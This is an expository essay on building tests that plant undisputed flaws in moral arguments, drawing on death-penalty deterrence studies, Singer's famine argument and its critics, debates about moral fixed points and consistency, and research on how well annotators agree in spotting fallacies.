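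Donohue and Wolfers (2006), in *Uses and Abuses of Empirical Evidence in the Death Penalty Debate*, reproduced the estimate from the original data and then varied the analysis. For example, the 2003 paper describes a single variable for the Republican vote in the latest election, but the computer code had six, one for each election. These are the results for the version of the model behind the famous figure, where a negative number means lives lost:

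| Analysis | Net lives saved per execution |
|---|---|
| As in the original code | 18.5 |
| One vote variable instead of six | −17.7 |
| Texas left out | −41.6 |
| California left out | −28.7 |

Donohue and Wolfers worry that a choice as small as using one vote variable or six can turn eighteen lives saved into eighteen lost. They do not claim that one is better than six. They also applied the method to years in which states had no death penalty, where it should have found no effect. In five of the six versions of the model, each execution still appeared to save between 71 and 164 lives, even though no executions could have happened.

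The underlying problem is that executions are rare. The United States had 16,503 homicides in 2003 and executed 65 people. Even if each execution prevented eighteen murders, ten more executions would have prevented 180, about 1 percent of the total. A change that small is hard to detect because the homicide rate varies a good deal from year to year for other reasons. Donohue and Wolfers are confident that any effect is not large, but they are unsure whether executions reduce murder or increase it.

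Donohue and Wolfers report in *Estimating the Impact of the Death Penalty on Murder* (2009) that, in the data behind the figure of eighteen, the percentages of men and women in a county added up to anything from 71 to 157 instead of 100. Dezhbakhsh and Rubin replied in *From the 'econometrics of capital punishment' to the 'capital punishment' of econometrics* (2011) that their critics had examined too few studies and that the deterrent effect was robust. Joanna Shepherd told Congress in 2004 that economists had reached a very strong consensus that executions deter murder, but 88 percent of 76 leading criminologists surveyed in 2008 thought they do not.

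In *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012), a National Research Council committee concluded after reviewing the research that the studies were "not informative" about whether the death penalty lowers the homicide rate, raises it or leaves it unchanged. None of the studies accounted for the severity of the alternative punishments, although the relevant question is whether execution deters more than a long prison sentence does. They also relied on implausible assumptions about what potential murderers know about the risk of execution. In a table of these studies, the National Academies summarize the findings of one reanalysis as "all possible results". The committee added that a lack of evidence favors neither side.

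Later researchers have mostly used the synthetic control method instead, which compares a state that changed its policy with a weighted mix of other states whose murder rates had followed a similar path beforehand. *Death Penalty Statutes and Murder Rates* (Parker, 2021) compared seven states that had abolished the death penalty with 29 that kept it, and found no evidence that having a death penalty statute deters murder. *Estimating the effect of death penalty moratoriums on homicide rates* (Oliphant, 2022) looked at four states that paused executions and found small declines in homicide, none statistically significant. *The Impact of Execution Moratoriums on Homicide Rates* (Heflin, 2023) also found no significant effect in four states.

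These results make a large general effect harder to believe, but a believer in deterrence can still reply that executions deter murder only where they are frequent. As Sunstein and Vermeule report, Shepherd found a deterrent effect only in the six states that executed the most people, and none in 21 others. If that is right, a death penalty law that a state seldom uses would deter nobody, so abolishing it would not change the murder rate.

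### False, unsupported, disputed or supposed

A tester who planted the figure of eighteen as a false claim would have trouble defending the answer key. It is doubtful, perhaps very doubtful, but "doubtful" covers several complaints that a grader could make about a factual claim:

| Sentence in an argument | What a grader could correctly report |
|---|---|
| "The United States executed more than a thousand people in 2003." | The claim is known to be false. |
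| "Execution deters murder better than prison does." (The author offers no evidence.) | The claim has no support. |
| "Each execution prevents eighteen murders." | Experts dispute the claim. |
| "If each execution prevents eighteen murders, the state ought to execute." | The sentence does not assert that executions prevent any murders. |

Only the claim about 2003 is safe to plant. Official records settle it, and accepting them costs nobody their view of the death penalty.

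Missing support is less reliably a flaw, because every argument starts from premises it doesn't support. How much evidence an argument needs can also be a moral question. Sunstein and Vermeule point out that governments regulate pollutants before the science is conclusive, and they think a significant possibility of saving many lives should count for something even when the evidence is open to doubt. An opponent of the death penalty can answer that the state needs much better evidence before it kills someone. The two sides disagree about which mistake would be worse, so a grader who writes "not enough evidence" may be expressing an ethical view.

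People easily treat an unsupported claim as false or true, depending on their side. A heading in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2026) says that studies "consistently debunk" deterrence, but the text below it quotes the National Research Council's conclusion, which does not settle whether the death penalty deters murder. The center's *Does the Death Penalty Make Communities Safer?* cites falling murder rates from Oliphant's study without mentioning that the declines were not significant. In an April 2026 report, the US Justice Department repeated as settled fact President Trump's claim that capital punishment deters the most heinous crimes. A grader who accepts either side's account could be quite sure of an answer that the research does not support.

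When experts dispute a claim, the tester should not mark a grader down for accepting it. Donohue and Wolfers seem to have the stronger argument about the estimate that each execution prevents eighteen murders, and the later studies are consistent with their doubts. But a grader who trusts Dezhbakhsh and Rubin's reply has sided with published economists on a technical question, which is different from overlooking a flaw.

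Sunstein and Vermeule say they will take the evidence as given, and they ask skeptics whether they would still oppose execution if they became convinced that it saves lives. Their conclusion is that execution may be obligatory *if* it saves enough lives, so strictly they do not assert the factual premise set out above. A grader who replies that the figure is wrong has not refuted this conditional conclusion, but the reply does work against anyone who drops the "if" and concludes that the state ought to execute. Sunstein and Vermeule come close to encouraging this when they call the evidence impressive, so a tester who wants a purely conditional argument should write a new one.

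### When a false claim matters

Some known falsehoods make no difference to an argument. For example, the Supreme Court allowed executions to resume in 1976. If an author writes 1977, a grader can correct the date without weakening the case for execution. The planted falsehood should therefore be a material claim, meaning a premise the argument needs to support its conclusion. The tester can check this by replacing the false sentence with the correct one and seeing whether the argument still supports its conclusion.

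The same falsehood can be material in one argument and idle in another. Take the claim that each execution prevents ten thousand murders. Nobody in the deterrence debate believes anything like it, since the 65 executions of 2003 would have prevented 650,000 murders in a single year. Now suppose a consequentialist, who judges punishments by their results, argues:

> The state ought to use whichever punishment saves the most innocent lives. Each execution prevents ten thousand murders, and no other punishment prevents as many. So the state ought to execute murderers.

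Without the figure, nothing in the passage connects execution with saving lives. A retributivist might use the same figure like this:

> Murderers deserve to die, and the state ought to give offenders what they deserve. Each execution also prevents ten thousand murders. So the state ought to execute murderers.

Here a grader can cross out the false sentence and the conclusion still follows from the others.

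Graders will also differ over how much the error matters to the question of execution. A utilitarian may think it leaves the consequentialist passage with nothing that could justify executing anyone. A retributivist may think it matters little, because they would support execution even if it prevented no murders. Someone who thinks execution would be wrong even if it prevented thousands of murders may also think the error matters little. But all three can see that the figure is false and that the consequentialist passage depends on it. The tester should ask about those two points and not about how serious the error is. An overall mark out of ten would mix the graders' ability to find the error with their views on what justifies punishment.

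Retributive arguments can also contain material falsehoods. Suppose someone defends the American death penalty by arguing that it gives murderers what they deserve, since states execute nearly everyone they sentence to death. The National Research Council reported that states had executed only 15 percent of the people sentenced to death since 1976, and that courts had reversed a large share of the sentences. If this person has no other reason to think the system gives murderers what they deserve, correcting the claim removes the argument's support.

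### Changing facts and loaded words

A sentence that was false when the tester wrote it may later become true. In 2021, a tester could have planted the claim that the American homicide rate was at its lowest since at least 1900, which was plainly false because the rate had risen steeply in 2020. *What's Driving the Homicide Decline?* (Roberts, 2026) reports that by 2026 the rate had fallen to that level. A tester still using the old answer key would reward graders for calling a true sentence false, and a language model trained mostly on older text might well do so. The tester can prevent this by dating the sentence ("in 2021, the homicide rate was...").

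Expert opinion can change too, even about events that are long past. Claims about what a particular document concludes are safer, because later research may overturn the conclusion but won't change the fact that the document reached it.

Some sentences sound factual but contain a moral judgment, as "execution is murder" does when "murder" means wrongful killing. The judgment in "cruel" is harder to spot. Two people can agree on how long a lethal injection takes and how much pain the prisoner feels, yet disagree about whether it is cruel, because calling it cruel normally condemns it. Sunstein and Vermeule note that many opponents of execution consider it inherently cruel. If a tester planted "execution is not cruel" as a false claim, those opponents would report it at once, but supporters would not, because they have no reason to consider it a flaw.

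If two graders who agree on every measurement and record could still disagree about the sentence, the tester should replace it with one of the measurements.

### A plain falsehood in both execution arguments

The National Research Council's review offers a convenient pair of falsehoods, because people on either side might wish that it had supported them. The case against execution could defend its premise about prison like this:

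> Life imprisonment protects the public as well as execution does. The only evidence for this is the National Research Council's 2012 review, which concluded that execution prevents no more murders than life imprisonment.

The case for execution could defend its premise about saving lives like this:

A false factual claim is an uncontroversial flaw in a moral argument. Suppose someone argues that execution saves more innocent lives than any available alternative, and the only evidence offered is that the National Research Council's 2012 review, *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, reached that conclusion. The evidence is false. *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* concluded that existing studies do not show whether capital punishment increases, decreases or has no effect on homicide rates.

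The committee reached neither conclusion, as anyone can confirm from the summary of its report. Graders can admit this even if they are certain that execution does or doesn't deter murder. The falsehood also matters to the premise it supports, because if the passage described the review correctly, the author would have no evidence left for the claim about prison or execution.

A grader has found the flaw if they report that the review did not reach the conclusion attributed to it. Objecting that "execution doesn't deter murder" is not enough, because that takes a side in the dispute about deterrence without addressing the false sentence. Objecting that "one review can't prove this" is not enough either, because that only challenges the support for the claim. For the versions without the flaw, the tester can describe the review correctly, introduce the premise about prison or execution with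 "suppose that", and begin the conclusion with "in that case". A grader who then reports a false claim has mistaken a supposition for an assertion.

A grader who reasons perfectly can still miss this flaw if they have never heard of the review, whereas they could catch a circular argument or a word that changes its meaning by reasoning alone. A tester who wants to measure reasoning should therefore attach the committee's summary to both passages. Without the summary, the test also measures what graders happen to know, or how well they search if they may look things up, so the tester should not pool detection rates from tests with and without it.

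## Contested moral premises and whether any are plainly false

If false factual claims can serve as planted flaws, a tester may want to plant false moral claims too. But it is hard to find one that graders of every ethical view must reject. Moral premises are often more open to dispute than they seem, as a famous argument about famine relief shows.

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that people in rich countries do wrong when they spend money on things like fashionable clothes instead of giving it to famine relief. His example was East Bengal, where war, poverty and a cyclone had made at least nine million people refugees by November 1971. Keeping them alive for a year would cost about £464 million, and donors had given about £65 million.

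Peter Singer offers two versions of the principle behind this conclusion. The strong version is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. The moderate version is that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. Both imply that someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, since muddy clothes matter so little. But the strong version can require people to keep giving until another gift would cause them and their dependents as much suffering as it relieved. Singer believes the strong version but offers the moderate one to show that even a weaker principle would transform life in rich countries.

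### The ponds outside Lisa's bank

Timmerman, in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*, sets out the argument roughly like this, with a version of the strong principle as its second premise:

1. It is bad when people suffer or die because they lack food, shelter or medical care.
2. It is wrong not to prevent something bad if you can do so without giving up anything nearly as important.
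3. You can prevent such suffering and death by donating to aid agencies, and you would not have to give up anything nearly as important.
4. So it is wrong not to donate to aid agencies.

The argument is valid. If the premises are true and you do not donate, you fail to prevent something bad that you could have prevented without sacrificing anything nearly as important, which is wrong by the second premise. (You might prevent the same suffering in another way, such as by nursing refugees, but an extra clause would cover that case.) Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject a premise.

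Some critics reject the third premise. Moral libertarians, who believe we have a duty not to harm others but no duty to help them, must reject the second. Travis Timmerman finds the libertarian view dubious but rejects the second premise too, because of an imaginary case. Hackers are taking $200 from Lisa's bank account every five minutes, and will stop only when she walks into the bank. On her way there, she passes hundreds of ponds, each with a drowning child. Saving a child takes her about five minutes, and once she enters the bank, all the remaining children will drown. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

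$200 is never nearly as important as a child's life. The second premise therefore requires Lisa to keep saving children until she has little left beyond what she needs to live a healthy life, and never to rebuild her savings. Timmerman thinks morality lets her stop early enough to afford a trip to the theatre at least once in, say, eighty years. If it does, the second premise is false, because it allows no exceptions. Timmerman adds that readers of the original pond case imagine a rare emergency. They can believe they must ruin their clothes once to save a child without believing they must make such sacrifices all their lives.

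Singer had already answered the objection that the principle asks too much. He replied that this criticizes our ordinary standards, not the principle, and that the conclusion stands unless somebody refutes the principle or the reasoning. He is also suspicious of gut reactions to particular cases, so he might dismiss the reaction to Lisa's case. Timmerman answers that the original pond case depends on a similar reaction, so either both cases count as evidence or neither does. But he concedes that his example will not persuade consequentialists who give everyone's interests equal weight. Logins's *Save the children!* (2016) criticized Timmerman's example, and Timmerman's *Save (some of) the Children* (2018) replied that one of the criticisms rests on a common misunderstanding of Singer's argument.

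Falling back on the moderate principle makes the premise easier to accept but weakens the conclusion. Lisa could say that a life without theatre, books or a home of her own is a morally significant sacrifice. In a postscript, Singer agrees with the philosopher John Arthur that people could even consider fashionable clothes morally significant "without being obviously irrational". Singer still expects most people to admit that they spend a good deal on things that are insignificant by their own standards, but he concludes that the moderate principle makes the duty to help too easy to avoid.

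### Disagreeing with a premise and finding a mistake

A grader who marks Singer's second premise as a flaw may be right, and may have an excellent reason, but is expressing an ethical view about how much people owe to strangers. The grader has not found an error in reasoning, since Singer states the premise openly and his conclusion follows from it. A consequentialist who understands the argument just as well will leave the premise unmarked.

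Singer's paper also criticizes an argument that contains a real error in reasoning. The argument is that if everyone in my circumstances gave £5, there would be enough for the refugees, and I have no reason to give more than anyone else in my circumstances, so I have no obligation to give more than £5. Singer points out that the conclusion omits the condition. The premises support only the claim that I would have no obligation to give more than £5 if everyone else gave £5, and everyone else will not. A libertarian who thinks that nobody has to give anything can accept this criticism while still believing the argument's conclusion.

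Timmerman's paper points out that the duty to save one child from one pond does not logically entail Singer's second premise. Readers can likewise accept this point without taking a side. Even Singer's supporters can agree, since they can offer the premise as the best explanation of that duty. But they cannot agree that Lisa may go to the theatre, so a tester could use only the point about entailment in a scoring key.

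Careful raters have trouble keeping their own views out of such judgments. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that when an argument rests on a contentious view and a critique merely rejects that view, rating the critique amounts to deciding who is right. They found a similar problem with critiques that appeal to an imaginary case. One position in their dataset was that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compared a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth, and argued that the two are equally unfree. Four raters gave it overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. After hours of discussion, they still disagreed considerably about how compelling the comparison was. Conflicting intuitions caused relatively little of the raters' disagreement overall, though Cooper and colleagues allow that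 this might differ with other raters.

Philosophers' views on moral theory are divided enough to make this a serious problem for a tester. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report the results of the latest PhilPapers Survey, conducted in late 2020 by the online philosophy index of that name. Respondents could endorse more than one theory:

| Theory | Accept or lean toward it | Endorse only this theory |
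|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics (right action is what a person of good character would do) | 37% | 25% |
| Deontology (some acts are wrong even if they have the best results) | 32% | 20% |
| Consequentialism (only results determine what is right) | 31% | 21% |

Another 18 percent gave some other answer. The survey went to 7,685 philosophers, nearly all of whom work in English-speaking countries or publish in English, and only 23 percent completed it, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole profession. But they make it very unlikely that most philosophers would accept any one theory as the standard for correct answers.

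Philosophers agree more about some practical questions. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 75 percent of respondents hold or lean toward the view that capital punishment is impermissible, and 18 percent hold or lean toward the opposite view. A tester who treated the majority view as correct would mark down nearly a fifth of these philosophers for their view, however well they reasoned.

### Moral claims that seem impossible to deny

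Some moral claims are much harder to reject than Singer's principle, such as the claim that killing people for fun is wrong. A grader who lets an argument deny this without marking it as a flaw seems unfit to judge moral arguments. Utilitarians, Kantians and divine command theorists each have their own reasons to reject the denial, and their agreement seems to make it an uncontroversial flaw.

Error theorists are an exception, since they think that nothing is wrong, but only about 5 percent of respondents to the PhilPapers survey accept or lean toward error theory. About 5 percent also accept or lean toward skepticism about the external world, and testers don't stop planting false statistics because of the skeptics. It can seem arbitrary to stop planting false moral claims because of error theorists.

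In 2014, Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau offered a deeper reason for treating some moral claims as settled. They argued that these claims, which they call the moral fixed points, are conceptual truths, like the claim that unmarried men are bachelors. Evers and Streumer discuss several of their examples in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?* (2016). One is that it is wrong to slaughter people for recreation, where "wrong" means that there is a moral objection that something else could outweigh. Another is that there is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy and requires very little sacrifice.

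Cuneo and Shafer-Landau hold that a system of rules is not a morality unless it includes claims such as "killing people for fun is wrong." In their view, someone who denies these claims either lacks the relevant moral concepts or fails to see what those concepts imply. If they are right, a grader who accepts "there is nothing wrong with killing people for fun" has made a conceptual mistake, like a grader who accepts that some bachelors are married. A tester could then plant that statement in an argument as a flaw without taking a side in ethics.

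Daan Evers and Bart Streumer reply with an analogy. A Christian might think that any faith without the claim "God rewards benevolence" is not Christianity, but that would not make the claim a conceptual truth, because God might not exist. At most, it is a conceptual truth that *if* God rewards anything, God rewards benevolence. Similarly, the concept of wrongness may guarantee that slaughtering people for recreation is wrong if anything is, but not that anything is wrong. Error theorists can accept this conditional claim, so they can fully understand moral concepts and still deny that such slaughter is wrong.

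Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could object that nobody needs to add "if anything is a bachelor" to the claim that unmarried men are bachelors. Evers and Streumer answer that a man only has to be unmarried to be a bachelor, whereas recreational slaughter can be wrong only if there is such a thing as wrongness.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could deny this and say that the slaughter is enough. Evers and Streumer think that this would count too many claims as true. They imagine an "anti-moralist" who has a concept, wrong-anti, that guides action and blame just as our concept of wrongness does. The anti-moralist considers it a conceptual truth that it is wrong-anti to stop people from slaughtering others for recreation. If a concept and an act that fits it are enough to make a moral claim true, the anti-moralist's claim seems as secure as ours. Moral realists usually reply that wrongness is real and wrongness-anti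 is not, but that brings back the extra requirement. Philosophers have continued to debate the fixed points, including in Kyriacou's *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency* (2017), a reply to another critic.

The reply from Evers and Streumer also helps to explain why error theorists are a bigger problem for the tester than skeptics about the external world. A skeptic about the external world doubts that anyone can know how many people the United States executed in 2003, but does not believe the planted figure. An error theorist believes that "there is nothing wrong with killing people for fun" is true. Such a person may hate killing and want to prevent it. (Streumer himself defends an error theory about all normative judgments, and argues that nobody can believe it, including him.)

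The tester can ask error theorists a conditional question: "Assume that some acts are wrong. Is this premise about killing for fun then acceptable?" Evers and Streumer's conditional allows an error theorist to answer no, as nearly everyone else would. So a few moral claims could serve as planted flaws if the instructions include that assumption.

A test based on these claims would be very easy to pass, however, because authors seldom rely on premises that contradict them, such as that killing for fun is permissible. Their premises usually go well beyond the fixed points. For example, it is a fixed point that there is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy, but Singer needs the far stronger claim that it is wrong not to help, even when helping requires a great sacrifice.

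### Judging like cases differently

Inconsistency looks like a more useful flaw to plant. If an author condemns one lie but excuses another that does not seem relevantly different, a grader could object without claiming to know whether either lie is wrong.

R. M. Hare thought consistency of this kind was part of the meaning of moral words. On his view, moral judgments are universalizable, meaning that anyone who makes a moral judgment about one case must make the same judgment about every case with the same general features, whoever is involved. In one of his examples, B wants to send A to prison for not paying a debt, but B owes money to C in the same way. If B says that he ought to imprison A, B must accept that C ought to imprison B, or point to a difference between the cases other than who is involved.

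A closely related idea is supervenience, the thesis that two things cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. In Hare's example, nobody can say that Saint Francis was a good man but that another man with exactly the same circumstances, character and conduct was not.

Both ideas are widely accepted, but they rarely settle a dispute, because any two real cases differ somehow. To show that an author is inconsistent, a grader has to claim that none of the differences matters, which is often a moral claim. Singer says that if we accept "any principle of impartiality, universalizability, equality, or whatever", we can't discriminate against people merely because they are far away. Universalizability in Hare's sense does not imply this. The principle "Everyone ought to help those nearest to them first" names no particular person and applies to everyone alike. The same is true of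 Arthur's view, which Singer rejects, that each of us may give more weight to our own interests because they are our own. Singer may be right that distance is irrelevant, but a grader can disagree without contradicting themselves.

Moral particularists go further and deny that a feature must count the same way in every case. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, gives the example of a borrowed book. That I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it. But if I discover that you stole it from the library, it may be no reason at all. A particularist can accept supervenience, since cases alike in every respect must get the same verdict. But a particularist denies that someone who condemns one lie because it was a lie must count dishonesty against the next one. In the PhilPapers survey, 34 percent of respondents accepted or leaned toward particularism, and 55 percent toward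 generalism, the view that morality depends on general principles.

Every side condemns a contradiction among an author's own claims. This happens when the author states a rule without exceptions, admits that a case meets the rule's conditions, and then denies what the rule implies about that case. Hare would object at once. Dancy would reject the rule, but could see that nobody can consistently hold both the rule and the exception. An error theorist can see this too, without believing that anything is right or wrong. Philosophers who think that some contradictions are true usually have in mind odd sentences such as "this sentence is false", not claims about punishment.

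The tester can plant such a contradiction by adding a second case to each execution argument. The case against execution would include this:

> The state ought never to use a punishment that sometimes kills innocent people when an available alternative protects the public equally well. Forced labor in quarries sometimes kills innocent people, and ordinary imprisonment is available and protects the public equally well. But it is false that the state ought not to use forced labor in quarries.

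And the case for execution would include this:

> The state should always use a punishment that saves innocent lives when no available alternative saves as many. Long prison sentences for arson save innocent lives, and no available alternative saves as many. But it is false that the state should use long prison sentences for arson.

The tester should ask whether the sentences in the passage could all be true together. Asking whether the conclusion follows would not work, because in standard logic any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. As with false factual claims, the tester should not ask how serious the flaw is, since graders may disagree about whether deleting the remark about quarries or arson would repair the argument.

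To make versions without the flaw, the tester can change the second sentence so that the extra case no longer meets the rule's conditions. For example, the tester could write that no available alternative to forced labor would protect the public equally well, or that some alternative to long sentences for arson would save more lives. The author still treats the two punishments differently, but without contradiction. A grader who reports an inconsistency in one of these versions has relied on their own sense of which cases are alike instead of reading the rule.

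### The opening rules about execution

The argument for execution shows a drawback of leaving contested moral premises out of the test. It begins with a rule that the state must use whichever punishment saves the most innocent lives, however cruel it is. Under this rule, the state would have to boil murderers alive if that deterred more murders than any other punishment, and execute drunk drivers if that saved more lives than fining or imprisoning them.

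This may be the best objection to the argument, and a teacher marking the argument as an essay would probably praise a student who raised it. But a utilitarian grader might accept these implications, as Singer accepts the demands of his own principle. The tester therefore cannot count the rule as an uncontroversial flaw, and a grader can find every planted flaw without asking whether the rule is plausible.

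The rule in the case against execution also has surprising implications. Prison sometimes kills innocent people, because courts convict some people wrongly and prisoners attack one another. If electronic tags protected the public just as well and never killed anyone, the rule would forbid prison. Some readers would welcome that, but others would think serious offenders deserve to lose their liberty even if tags kept everyone just as safe.

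The tester can recover part of what is missing by asking what each rule implies. Graders of every ethical view can agree that one rule would require boiling murderers alive if that saved the most innocent lives, and that the other would forbid prison if harmless tags worked equally well. Timmerman worked out such implications when arguing against Singer's principle, but also had to decide whether an implication was bad enough to refute it. The tester has no neutral way to grade that decision.

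## Whether readers agree on flaws in practice

If graders of every ethical view must accept a flaw, competent readers should mostly agree on whether an argument has it. But people who label fallacies in ordinary text usually agree only moderately. Scorers of tests with planted flaws agree much more, largely because they use the same answer key.

### Fallacies in ordinary text

Raw percentages overstate agreement because readers sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two readers each call 80 percent of a set of passages fallacious. Even if they chose passages at random, they would agree on 68 percent of them, because both would say "fallacious" 64 percent of the time and "not fallacious" 4 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two readers agree on 84 percent, kappa is (84 − 68) / (100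 − 68), or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with more than two readers and with missing labels.

In *MAFALDA*, Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) gathered agreement figures from earlier projects before labeling fallacies themselves. One of these projects used gamma, a measure of agreement that also compares where each reader thinks a fallacy begins and ends.

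| Text | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Online discussions | Spot *ad hominem* attacks | Kappa 0.79 |
| Online discussions | Look for one type of fallacy at a time | Kappa 0.515 (0.38 to 0.64, depending on the type) |
| American political debates | Label several types | Alpha 0.46 to 0.60 |
| News articles | Mark and label propaganda techniques | Gamma 0.26, or 0.60 after readers reconciled their labels |

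Spotting *ad hominem* attacks was the simplest task, but agreement was low when readers had to sort the attacks into kinds, such as guilt by association.

Some of these disagreements are only about names. Suppose someone argues that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one. Two readers both think the argument is bad, but one calls it a false cause and the other calls it an oversimplified cause, since an earlier win might help a little. Other disagreements depend on what readers add to the text. "Are you for America? Vote for me" presents a false choice only if the reader infers "or else you are against America". Readers also differ in background knowledge, so a warning that people who don't use disinfectant will catch Covid-19 can seem sensible to one reader and alarmist to another who believes that the virus does not spread on surfaces.

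Helwe and colleagues' remedy is to let the answer key contain several correct labels for the same passage and to accept any of them. The set can include "no fallacy", in which case a reader who reports nothing loses no marks. They labeled 200 texts this way and found 260 fallacies. A tester can do the same for flaws that graders may describe in different words, such as the shift in the meaning of "dangerous". But if "no fallacy" is also an acceptable answer, the passage does not contain an uncontroversial flaw, and the tester should leave it out.

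More time and discussion improve agreement only up to a point. In *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025), two experts looked for 20 types of fallacy in 1,440 Italian social media posts about migration, climate change and public health. They worked in five rounds and discussed their differences after each, correcting mistakes and lapses of attention but keeping genuine differences of interpretation. This took about 380 hours. At the end, their agreement, measured by gamma, was 0.62 on where the fallacies were and 0.54 on their types. Agreement after discussion had stayed fairly stable from round to round.

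The experts agreed most on "doubt" and "slogan", both at 0.71, though a slogan need not contain an error in reasoning. Agreement on circular reasoning was 0.54, but they marked only 20 instances between them. Agreement was just 0.37 on a category that combined equivocation with vagueness. Since vagueness is a matter of degree, this does not show how well readers would agree on an equivocation where the argument fails on every consistent reading of the term. But it is a reason not to ask graders whether a passage is "vague or ambiguous".

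Readers also differ about which values an argument relies on. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) examines the value labels that four people gave to arguments on controversial topics. One argument says that a multi-party system would bring forward fresh ideas. A reader might connect this with equal opportunity, or with achievement and personal security. Agreement ranged from fair to substantial depending on the value, as measured by Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two people. All four labelers had a Western background, so a more varied group might have disagreed more. They were not looking for flaws, but similar disagreement could arise when a tester asks graders to name a missing moral premise. Graders may agree that there is a gap but fill it with different values, so the key should accept any premise that closes it.

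### Planted fallacies that experts dispute

Planting a fallacy does not guarantee that readers will see it. Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024), in *CoCoLoFa*, paid 143 crowd workers to write comments on news articles. The researchers told each worker which of eight fallacies to include, or to include none, and the language model GPT-4 suggested revisions. Two experts with doctorates in linguistics then labeled 237 of the comments. These are some of the kappas:

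| Type | Expert 1 and assigned label | Expert 2 and assigned label | The two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to the majority | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Slippery slope | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Hasty generalization | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| False dilemma | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| No fallacy | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Average of all nine labels | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

On average, the experts rated their confidence in their own labels at 4.53 out of 5. They mostly disagreed about whether a comment contained a fallacy at all, rather than which fallacy it contained, so an answer key that accepted several fallacy names for the same comment would have resolved few of their disagreements.

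Yeh and colleagues identify three sources of disagreement. First, definitions overlap and vary. In some datasets "appeal to authority" means citing a false authority, and in others it means citing a real one without further evidence. Second, readers set different thresholds for calling something a fallacy. In a comment about abortion law, one writer argued that the majority's voice should guide lawmakers because that is what democracy is about. One expert called this a fallacy, while the other thought it legitimately explained what the writer meant by democracy. Third, writers and readers may focus on different parts of a comment, so that a reader finds a fallacy the writer did not intend. In 12 of the 237 comments, the experts thought the reasoning resembled a fallacy but was acceptable.

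The dispute about abortion law is partly about how far lawmakers ought to follow the majority, which is a question of political morality. A tester who planted that comment as a fallacy would be planting a contested moral premise. The other types in the study also require judgments of degree, such as how many cases a generalization needs or how likely the bottom of a slippery slope is. None of them is a formal error or a restated reason. The low kappas are therefore little evidence of whether readers would dispute a step that affirms the consequent, where a counterexample can settle the matter.

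### An essay test with a key

In 1985, Robert Ennis and Eric Weir published a test that comes closer to what someone testing moral graders needs. Students read a letter to a newspaper editor that argues for a parking ban and contains a flaw in most of its paragraphs. They write a reply assessing the letter's reasoning, and scorers mark the reply using a guide.

Ennis (2005), in *Supplement to the Test/Manual Entitled the Ennis-Weir Critical Thinking Essay Test*, collected results from 24 studies that used the test. Where the studies reported how closely scorers' marks matched, the figures ranged from 0.72 to 0.99 for college students and able eighth graders. They were 0.58 and 0.61 for a class of fifth and sixth graders, who Ennis suspects were too young for the test.

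These figures are not comparable with the kappas for ordinary text, because the scorers had a guide that showed where the letter's flaws were. For instance, one paragraph of the letter relies on a police chief's traffic study, and a good reply considers other explanations for the study's results. The scorers only have to judge how well a student has done that, so their marks can match closely even if an independent reader would reject the guide's assessment of the paragraph.

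Ennis makes the same point about "reliability", which in testing means only consistency. A highly reliable test can completely fail to measure what it is supposed to measure. In two groups of students, scores on the Ennis–Weir test correlated at only 0.37 and 0.28 with scores on the Watson–Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, a well-known multiple-choice test. Ennis was not surprised, because the two tests have different formats and rest on different ideas of critical thinking. But with correlations this low, a student could do well on one test and poorly on the other, and consistent scoring would not show which result to believe.

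An experiment that Ennis describes helps separate overlooking a flaw from disputing it. Norris and Hollett gave each of 64 high school students one of three versions of the test. The average score was 8.8 on the ordinary version, 9.4 when the instructions included general advice, such as to think of alternatives, and 14.5 when a specific hint followed each paragraph. The groups had only about 21 students each, but the much higher average with specific hints suggests that many students could recognize a weakness once they knew what to look for.

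A tester can use hints in the same way after recording the grader's unaided answer. If a grader misses the invalid step about prison, the tester can mark the step and ask again whether its conclusion could be false while its premises are true. A grader who now says yes had overlooked the flaw. If competent graders still say no and can explain why, the answer key may be wrong.

### When the key is wrong

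The Watson–Glaser test shows how a key can go wrong even on simple questions. Employers in many countries use the test for hiring and promotion. Possin (2014), in *Critique of the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal Test*, found an item about a school system with 52 classes of 10 to 40 pupils each. According to the key, it follows that there are at least 550 pupils. But 52 times 10 is 520. Everyone who marks the item with that key will agree perfectly, and everyone will be wrong. (Later versions of the test omit the item.)

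Possin also argues that people who know more logic could score lower. In one item, all members of an orchestra enjoy playing classical music and practice for long hours. According to the answer key, it follows that some musicians who practice for long hours enjoy classical music. In modern formal logic, "all members of the orchestra" can be true of an orchestra with no members, so the conclusion does not strictly follow. A student who knows this may choose the answer marked wrong. Possin thinks a charitable reader should grant that the orchestra has members, and recommends stating this in the instructions. The argument is based on a close reading of the items, not on trained logicians' scores, so it does not show how often knowing more logic lowers a score. Still, a tester could lose the best graders this way, and adding a sentence to the instructions is easy.

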